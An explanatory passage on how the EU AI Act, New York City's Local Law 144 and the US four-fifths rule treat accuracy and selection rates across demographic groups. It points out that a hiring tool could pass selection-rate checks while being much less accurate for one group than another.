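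The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires some reporting of accuracy by group for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex IV requires technical documentation to cover accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe performance for such groups "when appropriate". The Act does not require equal accuracy or set a maximum difference between groups, and its list of high-risk uses does not include moderating toxic speech.

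Other rules compare how often each group is selected. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules for the audit specify selection or scoring rates by sex and race. The four-fifths rule in the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures also compares selection rates. Ferrara and colleagues treat it as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, but the rule limits their ratio. Selection rates of 30% and 20% differ by 10 percentage points, which is within 0.2, but the second is two thirds of the first, below four fifths. A hiring tool could pass either check while being far more accurate for one group than for another.
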